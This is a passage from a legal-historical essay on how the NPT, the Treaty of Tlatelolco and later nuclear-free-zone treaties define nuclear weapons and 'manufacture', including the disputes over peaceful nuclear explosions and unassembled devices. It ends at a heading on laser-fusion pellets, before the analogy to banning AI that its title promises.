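# The NPT's undefined terms "nuclear explosive device" and "manufacture", and what they show about banning AI

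## What the treaty forbids and how it is to be read

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force on 5 March 1970, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. It now has 191 parties, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). All but five of them have promised never to "manufacture" a "nuclear explosive device". The treaty defines neither term, and governments and lawyers still disagree about what the promise covers, especially how much weapons research it rules out. People who now propose treaties against the most powerful kinds of artificial intelligence (AI) must likewise specify what they want to forbid and decide how much of the work leading up to it to forbid as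 well.

### Two classes of state

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published in full by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines only one term. Under Article IX, a "nuclear-weapon State" is one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device before 1 January 1967. Five states meet this definition. The United States exploded its first device in 1945, and the U.S. Department of State's official history of the negotiations, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, dates the other four: the Soviet Union in 1949, the United Kingdom in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state, and a country that exploded its first device after the cut-off could join only as one.

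The treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state uses both undefined terms. This caused no problems, because a state's status depended in practice on whether it had exploded a device before the cutoff date. A nuclear explosion is hard to dispute, and nobody had to determine when manufacture had begun.

In Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, other nuclear explosive devices or control over either to anyone, and not to "assist, encourage, or induce" a non-nuclear-weapon state to manufacture or acquire them. They do not promise to stop making their own, although Article VI obliges every party to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

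Article II binds the non-nuclear-weapon states, and most of the later argument concerns its wording. Each of these states undertakes not to receive nuclear weapons, other nuclear explosive devices or control over them from anyone. It also promises not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" any such weapon or device, and not to "seek or receive any assistance in the manufacture" of one. A state could break the last promise just by asking for help, but the help must be with "manufacture", so this promise also depends on the undefined word. Article II does not mention research, design, development or preparation, though the drafters used two of these words elsewhere in the treaty. The preamble refers to the "development of nuclear explosive devices" by the nuclear-weapon states, and Article V, on the civil use of nuclear explosions, refers to the cost of "research and development".

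Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards, meaning accounting and inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. All parties, including the five, must also refuse to supply such a state with nuclear material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" for producing it, unless safeguards will cover the material. Article III does not require inspections inside the five themselves. Other countries feared that this would put their industries at a disadvantage. According to the U.S. Department of State, the United States tried to calm them in December 1967 by offering to open its own facilities to inspection, except those with "direct national security significance". The other four later concluded safeguards agreements as well.

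Article IV, the other side of the bargain, preserves an "inalienable right" of all parties to develop research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, so long as they do so "in conformity with Articles I and II". The scope of the right therefore depends on the scope of the ban. If "manufacture" covers only the finished device, a state may do nearly everything else and stay within the treaty, but if it also covers early preparatory work, much of the science a state might claim under Article IV is in doubt.

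### From a decision to a bomb

The meaning of "manufacture" matters because the word might cover several kinds of work between a government's decision to build a nuclear weapon and the completion of a usable one. This work does not have to happen in a strict order. Calculation, for instance, can begin years before a state has any suitable material.

| Stage | What it involves | Other uses of the same work |
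|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Enriching uranium, or separating plutonium from used reactor fuel | Fuel for power and research reactors |
| Metal working | Turning the material into metal and shaping it | Some reactor fuels; ordinary industrial metallurgy |
| Calculation | Modelling on paper or by computer how a device would behave | Reactor design and safety; basic physics |
| Explosive testing | Trials with conventional high explosives, without a nuclear explosion | Mining, demolition, conventional arms |
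| Assembly | Putting the parts together as a complete device | None, unless one counts devices for civil explosions |
| Nuclear test | Setting a device off | None, with the same exception |

Fissile material is highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, and no nuclear explosive works without it. It is usually the hardest part to obtain and the most closely tied to civil industry. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, explains that gas centrifuges, which spin a uranium gas at high speed to concentrate one isotope, can produce both low-enriched uranium for power reactors and highly enriched uranium for weapons. Some reactors also run on highly enriched uranium. Reactors create plutonium as they run, and a state that wants it for a weapon must then separate it from the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing. The negotiators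 of the 1960s were well aware of this overlap between civil and military uses. The U.S. Department of State reports an estimate from the time that by 1985 the world's reactors would be making enough plutonium for 15 to 20 bombs a day.

The remaining work, turning fissile material into a usable weapon, is called weaponization. Much of it looks innocent on its own. In 2014 Iran agreed to answer IAEA questions about high-explosives research and studies of how neutrons travel through matter. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agency regarded both as possibly related to weapons development, but conventional arms makers also have reasons to research explosives, as reactor physicists do to study neutrons. Only assembling the weapon and conducting a nuclear test have practically no innocent explanation. A ban that began there would be easy to apply, but it would prevent little because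 the state would already have the bomb or be about to have it.

### What the inspectors do

The IAEA is older than the NPT, and Article III gave it a new job. Each non-nuclear-weapon state signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, in which it agrees to declare all its stocks of certain nuclear materials and the facilities that hold them. Inspectors then visit and monitor those facilities to detect whether any material is being diverted to weapons. The agreements also allow the agency to look for undeclared material and activities, but give it few tools for doing so. Many states have therefore accepted an additional protocol, a second agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. If a state breaks its agreement, the agency's Board of Governors, a committee of member states, can find it in noncompliance and report it to the UN Security Council.

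The IAEA reports that it applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024. Of these, 182 had comprehensive agreements in force, and 137 of those also had additional protocols. For 75 of the 137, the agency concluded that all nuclear material in the country, declared or not, remained in peaceful use. The EU gave the same figure in a 2026 statement to the agency's board, with the evaluation still open for another 63. These conclusions concern nuclear material, and the agency has limited authority to investigate suspected activities that involve none. Even when it finds noncompliance, the finding is about the safeguards agreement and does not decide what "manufacture" means in Article II.

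The NPT sets up no court or committee to rule on what its terms mean. The parties could add definitions by amendment, but Article VIII makes this very hard because a majority of all parties must approve, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then on the IAEA board. Even then, an amendment would bind only the states that ratified it. In practice, states have to interpret the wording agreed in 1968.

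### The rules of interpretation

Dörr and Schmalenbach (2012), in *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a standard commentary, observe that every legal text needs interpreting because none can be so perfect that it never leaves a doubt about its meaning. Articles 31 and 32 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) set out the accepted method for interpreting treaties.

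Strictly, the 1969 convention does not apply to the NPT, because its Article 4 limits it to treaties that states conclude after it came into force in 1980. But Article 4 also leaves in place any rule that binds states independently of the convention, and lawyers treat the rules on interpretation as customary law of this kind.

Article 31 requires a treaty to be interpreted in good faith, giving its words their ordinary meaning "in their context and in the light of its object and purpose". Context includes the rest of the text, its preamble and annexes, any side agreement that all the parties made when they concluded the treaty, and any instrument that some of them made then and the others accepted. Interpreters must also take account of any later agreement between the parties on what the treaty means, any later practice in applying it that establishes such an agreement, and other relevant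 rules of international law. A word has a special meaning, such as a technical one, only if it is established that the parties intended it.

Article 32 lets an interpreter use a treaty's drafting history (*travaux préparatoires*) to confirm a reading reached under Article 31. The interpreter may use it to determine the meaning only where Article 31 leaves that meaning "ambiguous or obscure" or leads to a result that is manifestly absurd or unreasonable.

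Article XI of the NPT makes the treaty's English, Russian, French, Spanish and Chinese texts equally authentic, so an argument about what a term means cannot rest on an English dictionary alone.

The word "transfer", in the same two articles, illustrates both the method and its limits. Hood (2026), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty’s Gordian Knot*, asks whether the ban on the "transfer" of nuclear weapons forbids the United States to station its own in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. A dictionary gives two relevant senses. To transfer can mean to convey from one place to another, which would make stationing a breach, or to make over possession or control, which would not, since the weapons remain under American control. The treaty's purpose does not settle which sense applies. Everyone agrees that the aim is to prevent proliferation, but the host states argue that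 no proliferation occurs until another state gains control of the weapons.

So Hood turns to the drafting history, where she counts a document only if it sheds light on an understanding common to all the states that negotiated the treaty. The United States explained its reading of "transfer" to the Soviet Union and to its allies in NATO, the Western military alliance, but she finds no evidence that the full negotiating committee in Geneva ever discussed it. The United States published the reading only when the treaty went to the US Senate, eight days after it had opened for signature. A Swedish diplomat said in 1999 that his country had signed without knowing of it. Hood concludes that statements to one country's legislature can rarely pass this test for a treaty with many parties. Her conclusion matters beyond stationing, because the fullest official account of what "manufacture" covers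 is American guidance from 1968 that also went to the Senate.

The method sometimes produces an answer. NATO governments also relied on the argument that the NPT would lapse in a general war. Hood rejects this on the text alone. Article X lets a state withdraw, on three months' notice, when extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and she argues that this procedure would make little sense if the treaty lapsed automatically. In 1985 the parties agreed that strict observance of Articles I and II was central to preventing proliferation "under any circumstances", which she counts as a later agreement that supports the same reading.

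Lawyers disagree about how soon an interpreter may consult a treaty's negotiating record. On the usual view, the steps in Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention come in a fixed order, and an interpreter who finds the text clear must stop there. *The Travaux of Travaux*, Mortenson's 2013 study of how states negotiated the convention, argues that its drafters intended nothing so rigid. They expected interpreters to consult drafting history in any seriously contested case, and they voted down attempts to confine its use to texts that were ambiguous or absurd. Both views allow the history for an admittedly unclear word, but the disagreement matters a great deal if a government claims that "manufacture" plainly means producing a finished object. The strict view would let that government refuse to look at what the negotiators said about the word, while Mortenson's would require it to look.

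The parties could in principle settle what the treaty's undefined terms mean by later agreement. They meet to review the treaty roughly every five years, and a document they adopt by consensus can count as an agreed reading if it expresses agreement on what a provision means. Their practice can also count if it is consistent and widely enough shared. But consensus among 191 states is rare. The May 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without a final document. It ended as the United States and Iran quarrelled over Iran's nuclear programme, and AP reports that even a watered-down draft failed.

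### The two questions left open

Article II thus leaves unclear exactly what is forbidden and when making it begins. "Nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices" plainly covers more than weapons, but the words alone do not make clear whether a full set of unassembled parts is already a device, or whether the ban covers a missile built to carry a warhead. (The American negotiators told their allies that it did not.) It is also unclear whether manufacture begins with the order to start, the first calculation, the shaping of the first metal part or the final assembly.

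## The Treaty of Tlatelolco's definition of a nuclear weapon

Latin American governments had already written an explicit definition of a nuclear weapon. It is in Article 5 of the Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America, which fourteen of them signed on 14 February 1967 in Tlatelolco, a district of Mexico City. The UN General Assembly had backed a Latin American zone free of nuclear weapons in November 1963, a year after the crisis over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Alfonso García Robles, Mexico's deputy foreign minister, chaired the commission that drafted the treaty and described its work to the United Nations in October 1967. A preliminary meeting in 1964 agreed that "denuclearization" would mean only "the absence of nuclear weapons", so that the region could keep developing civil uses of nuclear energy. The commission then held four sessions over about two years and adopted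 the final text unanimously. The treaty came into force on 25 April 1969, when Barbados became its eleventh party.

### Article 5, clause by clause

In Article 1, each party promises to use its nuclear material and facilities "exclusively for peaceful purposes" and to prevent the testing, use, manufacture, production, acquisition, receipt, storage, installation or deployment of nuclear weapons on its territory. Article 5 defines a nuclear weapon as a device that is "capable of releasing nuclear energy in an uncontrolled manner" and has "a group of characteristics that are appropriate for use for warlike purposes". The definition excludes most means of delivery. The current text, *Treaty of Tlatelolco* (2002), comes from OPANAL, the agency that oversees the treaty. It includes later amendments to seven articles, but none to Articles 1, 5 or 18, on which the argument depended.

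The word "device" limits the definition to an object that somebody has built. Stored plutonium is not a device, nor is an enrichment plant, a blueprint or a computer model of an explosion. Article 1 restricts some of these by allowing only peaceful uses of nuclear material and facilities, but it does not treat them as weapons. It is less clear whether an unassembled device counts as a weapon. A full set of parts in two separate rooms cannot explode, so a government could argue that it is not yet "capable" of releasing nuclear energy. Critics could reply that the parts already have that capability if technicians can put them together in an hour. Article 5 does not mention unassembled or partly assembled weapons, so it leaves room for both arguments.

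The words "in an uncontrolled manner" separate bombs from reactors. A reactor's operators hold the chain reaction at a steady rate, whereas in a bomb it grows out of control in a fraction of a second. Power stations, research reactors and ship reactors therefore fall outside the definition, although a warship's reactor might still breach Article 1. An American memorandum of 1970, enclosed in *Letter From the Under Secretary of State (Richardson)*, contrasted the treaty on this point with the NPT, which does not forbid non-explosive military uses of nuclear material. A "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives, also seems to fall outside the definition, since it starts no chain reaction. The word "capable" means that an untested device counts, and the clause sets no minimum size for the explosion.

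The requirement of characteristics suited to "warlike purposes" excludes badly designed reactors, which might otherwise count as nuclear weapons because they too could release energy out of control. But Article 5 does not list the characteristics or specify how many of them make "a group", and this omission caused nearly all the later trouble.

The definition's last sentence excludes anything that only carries or propels the device, as long as it is "separable from the device" and the two do not form an indivisible whole. A bomber is therefore not a nuclear weapon, and neither is a missile whose warhead can be detached, so a party to the treaty can own both. If the explosive and its engine formed a single inseparable unit, the whole unit would count as a nuclear weapon.

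### Why the drafters gave up on intention

The 1966 draft of the treaty defined a nuclear weapon more simply, as a device that could release nuclear energy in an uncontrolled manner and that its owner intended for military use. Eight days after the signing, García Robles told a meeting of non-aligned countries why the commission had abandoned this wording. India's ambassador to the Geneva disarmament talks reported the explanation to his government in *Telegram from Ambassador Trivedi on Eighteen Nation Committee on Disarmament* (Trivedi, 1967). According to the telegram, the objection was that a country could own a hundred devices and say that it did not mean to use them in war.

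The commission therefore looked for a test that an outsider could apply to the object itself. It considered defining a nuclear weapon as any device with all, or some, of a weapon's characteristics. If all were required, a state could evade the definition by leaving one out, such as the fuse. If some were enough, every nuclear explosive would be a weapon, and delegates objected that even a device for civil use may share certain features with a bomb. The commission compromised on "a group of characteristics", which lies somewhere between "some" and "all", but did not specify where.

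According to Trivedi, the final wording was a compromise. A number of delegates had wanted to drop the definition and the article on peaceful explosions, and to keep only Article 17, a general statement that the treaty does not prejudice peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Others wanted the treaty to expressly permit peaceful explosions, and still others wanted it to expressly ban them. Trivedi reports that García Robles accepted that the wording left some room for differing interpretations and that the treaty ultimately depended on faith among the Latin American countries.

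Trivedi asked whether the commission had considered keeping the test of intention and drafting the article on peaceful explosions more carefully instead. García Robles replied that only Panama and Nicaragua were interested in such explosions, and that neither would have the technology in the foreseeable future. But Brazil and Argentina soon claimed the right to them most firmly. The telegram is a second-hand record by a diplomat whose own government wanted to keep peaceful nuclear explosions legal. Still, García Robles had little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of a treaty he had just negotiated, and India's ambassador had little reason to invent García Robles's criticism of the intention test, because it did not help India's case.

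### Article 18 and civil explosions

In the 1960s engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions for large excavations, and the United States was considering using them to dig a new canal between the Atlantic and the Pacific. Panama and Nicaragua, which both hoped for a canal, asked in 1965 for a provision on such explosions. The provision became Article 18. Its first paragraph allows the parties to "carry out explosions of nuclear devices for peaceful purposes", including explosions with "devices similar to those used in nuclear weapons", or to collaborate with third parties for the same purpose. They must do so in accordance with the rest of the treaty, "particularly Articles 1 and 5".

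The article also requires a party that plans an explosion to notify the regional agency and the IAEA of the date, place, purpose and expected force of the explosion, and of the nature and source of the device. Under the third paragraph, which has not changed since the *Treaty of Tlatelolco* (1967) was signed, officials of both bodies may watch all the preparations and must have "unrestricted access" to the area around the site. The fourth paragraph allows parties to accept help from third parties.

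Governments disagreed about whether a Latin American state could build and explode its own device under these rules. Brazil said it could, declaring in a note to Mexico when it signed in May 1967, and again when it ratified, that Article 18 lets the parties carry out peaceful explosions "through their own means or in association with third parties". That August, its delegate in Geneva, Azeredo da Silveira, said the treaty permits "the manufacture of explosive devices for uses other than military". Argentina made much the same declaration as Brazil on signing, and an American embassy reported that the two governments had coordinated their statements. The UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1510th Meeting* (1967) records that in October Argentina's delegate repeated the claim and India's delegate welcomed Brazil's position.

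The wording of the first paragraph supports this reading. It mentions both explosions that the parties carry out and explosions on which they collaborate with others, and the drafters had no need to mention both if only collaboration was lawful. It also permits devices "similar to those used in nuclear weapons", which is hard to explain if every such device is itself a forbidden weapon.

Mexico and the United States read Article 18 the other way. They relied on its proviso that any explosion must comply with Articles 1 and 5. American officials noted that Brazil's declaration had left this proviso out. They argued that Article 5 makes any device with warlike characteristics a nuclear weapon, and that every nuclear explosive anyone knew how to build had those characteristics. Since Article 1 forbids the parties to make or acquire nuclear weapons, they concluded that a party may not build a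 civil device, although it may let a nuclear-weapon state carry out the explosion for it. A delegate to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament (ENDC) in Geneva likewise argued that the ban in Article 1 was absolute and that the right to peaceful use was conditional on respecting it.

The second of those steps is a claim about physics, which the United States defended in a note to the drafting commission. It argued that a programme to develop a civil explosive would be "essentially indistinguishable" from a weapons programme and would yield the same knowledge. The programme's owner could use the device as a weapon or readily adapt it, and neighbours would react as they would to a bomb. When the United States signed a protocol to the treaty in April 1968, and again when it ratified in May 1971, it also named the characteristics that Article 5 leaves unspecified. According to the UN General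 Assembly's *Status of the Implementation of General Assembly Resolution 2666 (XXV)* (1971), it said that weapons and civil devices share "large amounts of energy generated instantaneously from a compact source". By that list, every nuclear explosive counts as a weapon, because those characteristics are what make it an explosive.

Another way to draw up the list came from a newspaper editorial of February 1967, which Trivedi mentioned. It argued that a device without a casing and a fuse could be a civil one, because someone would still have to turn it into a weapon. A civil charge that engineers lower down a shaft does not need to be light, rugged or safe to carry in an aircraft. If "characteristics appropriate for use for warlike purposes" means features of that sort, some devices could fall outside the definition. But a state might need very little time to add those features, and an inspector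 who found the bare device would learn that the state could already make the hard part.

The American reading also has a difficulty, because Article 1 obliges the parties to refrain from "authorizing" the use of any nuclear weapon. If every nuclear explosive is a weapon under Article 5, a party that invited the United States to dig a canal with an American device would be authorizing the use of a weapon. American officials pointed to the fourth paragraph of Article 18, which the drafters had added at the Americans' suggestion, but that paragraph allows help only with explosions that the first paragraph permits.

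The United Kingdom's position avoids most of this. When it ratified the protocols in December 1969, it stated that Article 18 would not permit the parties to carry out peaceful explosions until technology had produced devices "not capable of being used for weapons purposes". This keeps both the ban and the permission, but suspends the permission until such devices exist. It fits the text better than the American version, though it still does not fit easily with the words about devices similar to those in weapons.

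The drafting history does not settle the matter. The commission deliberately removed intention from the definition, which counts against Brazil because a Brazilian device would have differed from a bomb mainly in its purpose. But delegates chose "a group of characteristics" because they thought civil devices would share only certain features with weapons, and they would hardly have needed a compromise if they had believed all nuclear explosives were alike. García Robles told the UN that the treaty left no "loophole" for evading the ban but was no obstacle to peaceful explosions. India quoted this remark with approval, which suggests that it could satisfy people on both sides.

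Some governments preferred to rely on inspection. India's delegate conceded that civil devices and weapons use the same technology, but argued that international safeguards could prevent anyone from stockpiling bombs. Pakistan's delegate hoped that the inspections in Article 18 would "minimize, if not entirely eliminate" the danger. The United States, however, worried that officials with unrestricted access to the site would learn how the device worked, and it interpreted the article's inspection paragraph as not covering anything that would reveal the design.

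### How the dispute ended

No court ever ruled on Article 18. Article 25 lets the parties take a dispute to the International Court of Justice only if all of them consent, and for many years the main opponents were not all bound by the treaty. The commission had disagreed about when the treaty should take effect, so it set demanding conditions, including ratification by every eligible state, and let any government waive them for itself. Mexico waived them at once. Brazil ratified without waiving them, and because Cuba had said it would not sign, the treaty did not bind Brazil. Argentina signed but did not ratify.

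The declarations had limited legal force, because under the Vienna Convention one party's statement counts as context only if the others accept it. Nicaragua had made a statement reserving the right to use nuclear energy for digging canals, and Trivedi argued that the other governments had accepted it by accepting Nicaragua's signature. García Robles answered that the treaty does not allow reservations and that the commission had simply included the statement in its records. The British and American declarations concerned the protocols, which are open to states outside the zone, and could not by themselves bind the Latin American parties. The views of those parties probably mattered more. The treaty had fifteen parties by 1970, and Richardson's memorandum reported that Mexico and, as far as American officials knew, most of the others shared the American view. Nicaragua was the only party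 known to disagree.

According to a record in the Wilson Center Digital Archive (1967), Brazil and Mexico argued the point again in front of other non-aligned delegations in November 1967, and neither gave way. The disagreement continued in the NPT negotiations, where García Robles reported that Argentina and Brazil would not support a treaty banning peaceful nuclear explosions.

The two countries changed their position in the early 1990s, when both had civilian governments and had begun to open their nuclear plants to each other. In a bilateral agreement of July 1991, they renounced all nuclear explosive devices for as long as no technical distinction between civil and military ones was possible. This wording, which is close to the British reading of 1969, let them accept the ban without admitting that they had misread Article 18. They also gave up little, because few people still expected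 nuclear explosives to be useful in civil engineering. They then joined the regional treaty fully. According to the United Nations treaty register, Argentina and Chile ratified one of its amendments on 18 January 1994 and Brazil on 30 May 1994, and the treaty took effect for each country on the day it ratified.

### What other treaties define

An earlier treaty definition appeared in the Paris protocols of October 1954, which admitted West Germany to the Western European defence system. In them, the West German government promised not to manufacture atomic weapons on its territory. An annex defined an atomic weapon by its capacity for mass destruction, injury or poisoning, whether by explosion or radioactivity, so a radiological weapon could qualify. It also counted as an atomic weapon any part or material "especially designed for" such a weapon or primarily useful in one, but excluded items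 used for civil purposes or research.

Three later treaties set up similar zones: Rarotonga (1985) for the South Pacific, Bangkok (1995) for Southeast Asia and Pelindaba (1996) for Africa. All three left out the reference to warlike characteristics.

| Treaty | Does a civil explosive count? | Does an unassembled device count? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris protocols, 1954 | Not addressed directly; the definition covers a "weapon" and excludes items in civil use | Yes, through the rule on specially designed parts |
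| Tlatelolco, 1967 | Disputed | Not addressed |
| Rarotonga, 1985 | Yes, whatever its purpose | Yes, and so does a partly assembled one |
| Bangkok, 1995 | Yes, because any nuclear explosive device is a "nuclear weapon" | Not addressed |
| Pelindaba, 1996 | Yes, whatever its purpose | Yes, and so does a partly assembled one |

The Rarotonga and Pelindaba wording closes both gaps in Article 5. It covers a device even if the state intends a peaceful use, such as digging a canal, and even if the core is kept in a different building. It is still narrower in one respect than the 1954 annex to the Paris protocols, which counted a single component made for a bomb as an atomic weapon. It is doubtful whether one component is a "device" in unassembled form when the rest does not exist. But the annex's wider rule was harder to apply, because somebody had to judge what a part was primarily useful for,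 and the exemption for research left room for argument about which research was civil.

The Latin American definition settled that reactors and separable missiles are not nuclear weapons, and the recorded disputes were not about them. It also established that a government cannot make a bomb lawful merely by promising not to use it in war. But because the definition replaced intention with characteristics, states argued instead about which characteristics are military. For a quarter of a century, the two Latin American states with the most advanced nuclear programmes rejected the answer that most of the treaty's parties gave. Article 1 also forbids "manufacture" and "production" without explaining either word, so even a state that agreed entirely on what a nuclear weapon is could not tell from the treaty when it had begun to make one.

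## What counts as a "nuclear explosive device" under the NPT

The NPT's negotiators knew of the Latin American definition but did not adopt it. In March 1966 the United States had proposed amendments to its own first draft that listed "nuclear weapons" among the definitions but left the meaning blank. Its delegate explained that the treaty needed a definition but that technical experts could write one later, and nobody ever filled in the blank. Shaker (1980), an Egyptian diplomat who took part in the talks, gives a possible political reason in his history *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, citing a former lawyer at the US arms control agency. A definition like the one in the Treaty of Tlatelolco might have drawn attention to how much the Soviet Union had conceded over American nuclear arrangements in NATO. For example, Tlatelolco's Article 5 excludes most means of delivery, and a similar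 clause in the NPT would have made explicit that the United States could go on supplying its allies with missiles and aircraft.

The negotiators instead widened the ban. The phrase "other nuclear explosive devices" first appeared on 24 August 1967, in the identical drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union submitted in Geneva. Shaker traces it to the partial test ban of 1963, which forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion, or any other nuclear explosion" in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. A 1962 American draft of the test ban would have allowed civil explosions under special controls. The Soviet Union rejected the controls, so the 1963 treaty banned civil explosions in those places too.

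### Why a canal charge counts as a bomb

The added words make the owner's purpose irrelevant. Without them, the treaty might have worked like the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which defines an atomic weapon as a device whose "principal purpose" is to serve as a weapon, a weapon prototype or a weapon test device, or to help develop a weapon. Under that definition, a government could argue that a nuclear charge for digging a canal is not a weapon. The NPT would still cover the charge as a nuclear explosive device. Shaker remarks that "nuclear explosive devices" would have been enough on its own, since every nuclear weapon is one. The ban also covers devices with a defensive purpose, such as nuclear demolition charges and the nuclear warheads of anti-missile systems.

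The United States gave the same reason as in the Latin American dispute, which was that civil devices and weapons use the same technology. The State Department's *Aide-Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1967), which US embassies delivered to governments around the world, said the civil devices "could easily be adapted for use as weapons". Most governments accepted this. Malaysia's delegate told the UN General Assembly in December 1967 that it was hard to know where to draw a line when the experts said there was no technical difference.

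Brazil and India did not deny that the technology was the same, but they rejected the ban. Brazil argued that a state able to carry out civil explosions would need several further steps to make weapons, and that a state could make weapons without any civil explosions at all. It also compared the ban to asking peaceful countries to stop making conventional explosives for industry. This comparison has some force, since the same chemicals can fill artillery shells and quarry charges and nobody proposes to ban them, but a single nuclear charge would alarm a neighbouring country in a way that a quarry's stock of explosives does not. India's delegate said that Switzerland made no cars but would not sign away the right to make them. Brazil proposed amendments to allow civil devices, and in the Geneva committee only India supported their aims.

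In exchange for the ban, Article V of the treaty obliges the parties to ensure that non-nuclear-weapon states can share in any benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, without discrimination and under international observation. The August 1967 draft had mentioned sharing these benefits only in its preamble. Under Article V, the charge for the devices must be as low as possible and must exclude the cost of research and development. A state that wanted to dig a canal or harbour could arrange an explosion through an international body or directly with a nuclear-weapon state, but it would never control the device.

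The service turned out to be of little value. Shaker, writing more than a decade after the treaty opened for signature, described the American work on civil explosions as at an early stage and beset by difficulties. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which has not come into force, forbids all nuclear explosions, including civil ones, so a state that observes it could not provide the service.

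India, which never joined the NPT, exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device on 18 May 1974. According to the *NPT Briefing Book 2019 Section Three* (2019), the material came from a research reactor supplied by Canada, and the explosion prompted the supplier countries to act on nuclear exports. Had India been a non-nuclear-weapon party to the treaty, the device would have breached Article II whether or not its purpose was peaceful.

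Some governments accepted the ban on civil devices only for as long as the technology remained the same as that of weapons. Japan's delegate said in May 1968 that the restrictions should logically cease to apply if science ever made it possible to tell the two apart. Italy said the same in a note when it signed the treaty in January 1969. The treaty contains no such condition. Shaker doubts that anyone could invent a nuclear explosive that is useless as a weapon, and adds that the parties could amend the treaty if somebody did. Amending the treaty fits its text better than letting the restrictions lapse, although amendments to the NPT are very hard to pass.

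### The American interpretations of April 1967

The United States also set out its interpretation of Articles I and II in written answers to questions from its allies. It gave these answers to the Soviet Union on 28 April 1967 and shared the same interpretations with NATO governments, and Australia had them by March 1968. The first answer states the general principle that the treaty deals with what is prohibited, not what is permitted, so anything that Articles I and II do not forbid remains lawful under them. The *Cablegram from Embassy in Washington to Department of External Affairs* (1968) records that an American official told Australian diplomats the prohibitions should be "read narrowly according to the strict words of the treaty".

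The same answer applies the principle to the word "weapon". Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, repeated it to the Senate in 1968. He said the treaty covers bombs and warheads and does not prohibit transferring delivery vehicles, as long as no bomb or warhead goes with them. An ally could therefore buy a missile designed to carry a nuclear warhead from the United States, as long as the United States kept the warhead.

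American officials said that the Soviet Union and the main delegations in Geneva saw the answers before publication and did not object. But Hood found that the Soviet Union never explicitly agreed to them. Nicholas Katzenbach, the under secretary of state, wrote in April 1968 that the Soviet Union "could not be expected to be bound by unilateral interpretations". Its silence is weak evidence of agreement because, according to Katzenbach, the United States had warned it of "a very serious problem" if it officially opposed the answers.

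Even without that silence, the NPT's text is enough to support the American reading of "nuclear weapons" as bombs and warheads. The preamble includes the goal of eliminating "nuclear weapons and the means of their delivery", and the second half of that phrase would be unnecessary if a missile were already a nuclear weapon. The text alone is not enough to support the more disputed American claims about stationing weapons abroad and about wartime.

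### Warships, dirty bombs and unassembled devices

Canadian government lawyers concluded in April 1968 that a nuclear-powered warship is not a nuclear weapon under the NPT, according to an Australian diplomat's report from Ottawa (Bailey, 1968, *Cablegram from Bailey to Department of External Affairs*). Such a ship might be called a nuclear weapon in the literal sense, because it is a weapon that runs on nuclear energy, and the lawyers accepted that "nuclear weapons", taken in isolation, need not mean only explosives. But they pointed out that, outside Article VII, the treaty's articles use those words only within the longer phrase "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices". The word "other" implies that the weapons are themselves explosive devices, and a ship's reactor is not one. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, had reached the same conclusion in 1966, when he told Congress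 that a nuclear-powered submarine was not a nuclear weapon because the nuclear power only propelled it. The Canadian lawyers cautioned that declarations by the negotiating governments might have the legal effect of widening the term.

Their reasoning also seems to exclude a radiological weapon, or "dirty bomb". Such a weapon is an explosive device and contains radioactive material, but its explosion is chemical. If "nuclear explosive device" means a device that produces a nuclear explosion, the term doesn't cover a dirty bomb. The Paris protocols of 1954 show that governments could write a wider definition when they wanted one, since the definition there covered radioactive poisoning as well as explosion.

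A bomb stored in parts is harder to classify. The later treaties for the South Pacific and Africa expressly cover unassembled devices, but the NPT and the Treaty of Tlatelolco do not. The better reading seems to be that the NPT covers them too, since a ban that a state could escape by taking its bomb apart would defeat the treaty's purpose. A government could argue that the later drafters would not have added the words if the plain term already included unassembled devices, but those drafters may only have been removing a doubt. The gap also matters less in practice than it might seem, because the dispute would be about Article II's separate bans on manufacture and on receiving assistance in manufacture. A state that has made a complete set of parts has surely done a good deal of manufacturing, and one that has obtained them from abroad has probably received assistance.

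The NPT sets no minimum yield, which leaves unclear whether very small explosions count. Zerriffi (2000), in *Legality of laser fusion under the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, reports that the US Department of Energy's internal orders defined a nuclear detonation as a very rapid nuclear reaction that releases more energy than four pounds (1.8 kilograms) of TNT. The same figure served as an informal limit in the CTBT negotiations until the United States decided to pursue a ban on explosions of any size.

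An American department's safety threshold does not bind the parties to the NPT, and it would be a bad test of whether something is a nuclear explosive device. In a typical experiment of this kind, conventional explosives compress a small amount of fissile material. The apparatus can closely resemble a bomb with too little material in it, and its owner might get a far larger explosion by adding more. Article II forbids devices, not explosions, so what the apparatus could do should matter more than the energy it released in one experiment. But the parties have not agreed on how close to a bomb an apparatus must be to count as a device.

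### The laser-fusion pellet

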